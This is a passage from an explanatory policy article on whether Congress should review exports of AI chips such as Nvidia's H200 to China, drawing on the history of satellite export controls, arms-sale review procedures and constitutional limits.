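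The 2013 defense act let the Commerce Department take back control of most satellite exports, which it did in November 2014. But Congress still bars sending American satellites and their parts to China, or launching them from there or on a Chinese rocket. The same ban covers North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism. The president can waive it case by case, but must find that the export is in the national interest and notify Congress.

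The ban did not stop China from developing its own satellites. China built and launched communications satellites for Nigeria in 2007 and Venezuela in 2008. Nobody knows whether it would have developed them more slowly if it had been able to buy American ones. Sacks and McGuire disagree about the same question for chips.

The parallel with chips is imperfect. Alcatel had spare capacity and could design satellites without American parts. Today no foreign chipmaker has a product equivalent to Nvidia's to sell in quantity, and American law covers chips made in Taiwan with American technology. Nvidia would therefore probably lose customers more slowly than Loral did if Congress put its chips on the weapons list. But the listing would harm allies more, because their companies use AI chips every day, while few of them ever bought a satellite. Over ten years, those companies would have good reason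 to pay for an alternative that the State Department did not control.

The United States regulated satellite exports to Canada and China under the same weapons law for about 14 years before Congress adopted strict rules for China and ordinary licensing for everyone else. That experience is a strong argument against classifying chips as weapons. It is a weak argument against a review limited to China, because Congress kept that part of the satellite law and made it stricter.

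### Secrecy and favoritism

Export licenses can be worth billions of dollars, and officials grant them in private to companies whose executives know the president. This is one argument for review whether or not chips are like weapons.

Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, that Congress should set chip export policy by law instead of leaving it to talks among the administration, China and technology executives. Senate Democratic leader Charles Schumer said at the same news conference that Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". In October 2025, Trump said he and Xi had discussed China's purchases of American chips, and about six weeks later he announced that China could buy the H200.

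At the December 3 hearing, Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's Republican chairman, asked whether the government could trust companies with such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren said Huang and his friends in the administration stood to make a lot of money from chip sales to China, and asked why the government had allowed the sales.

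The White House rejects this account. Its spokesman Kush Desai said the administration had built "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history" and accused Democrats of standing by while President Biden let critical technology go abroad. Biden also allowed Nvidia to sell some chips in China. A president's closeness to an executive does not show that a particular license was a favor, especially when BIS cleared only about a quarter of the chips requested.

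Suspicion is still damaging when nobody outside the executive branch can check it, and notifying Congress would help most with that. It would see the buyer, the quantity and the reasons before the sale, even if the public did not. Notice would help in the Gulf for the same reason, since officials have not explained why they promised MGX favorable treatment. A vote would add less, because companies can lobby members of Congress as well as officials, as Nvidia did against the GAIN AI Act. Moving chip export controls to the State Department would not help, since its secretary serves the same president.

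### Congress as a judge of chip sales

Few members of Congress know enough about processors, cloud computing and Chinese corporate law to judge whether 43,000 H200s would help Baidu serve the Chinese army. Khawam, who supports review, accepts that the executive branch is better placed to make detailed and urgent export decisions, and says Congress gave it the job for that reason.

The objection that Congress lacks technical expertise also applies to arms sales, where Congress relies on committee staff and asks the departments to explain themselves. Staff do not need to know how to design a chip to notice if every application lists the risk of diversion as low. Congress has done worse on purely technical questions, such as the computer-speed limits of the 1990s.

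Congress's lack of expertise is a better argument against a vote than against a notice. In a vote, all 535 members would have to decide on one transaction within 30 days, whereas a few staff members could go through the notices and spot the transactions that look wrong.

Opponents can also point out that Congress has never blocked an arms sale by resolution, and argue that copying the procedure would add paperwork without giving Congress any real power. Khawam answers that the formal vote is only a backstop to the private review, which presidents accept partly because they fear something worse. For example, after the Trump administration bypassed Congress over the Saudi sales in 2019, members of both parties threatened to abolish the emergency waiver.

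Arms review works as well as it does largely because presidents and Congress settle their differences in private, but they would have less to settle over chips. They usually agree that Israel or Japan should have American weapons and argue about the details, whereas they disagree about whether China should have H200s at all. Without private bargaining, a vote on chip sales would mostly give opponents a public platform and force the president to use some political influence on each veto. That may be worth having, though it is much less than the power to stop a sale.

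### The president's powers

Some critics' claim that any such review would intrude on the president's constitutional authority over foreign affairs is a weak objection to all three changes. Khawam counts four comprehensive laws on dual-use exports since 1949 through which Congress has delegated its own power over foreign commerce to presidents. No court has struck down the AECA's current procedure for blocking sales.

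The Constitution limits how strong the review could be. Under *INS v. Chadha*, any resolution blocking a license must go to the president, and Khawam warns that a law making committee holds binding, which would let one chairman veto a sale, could fail for similar reasons. Congress can still require notice, guarantee itself a vote or ban a sale outright.
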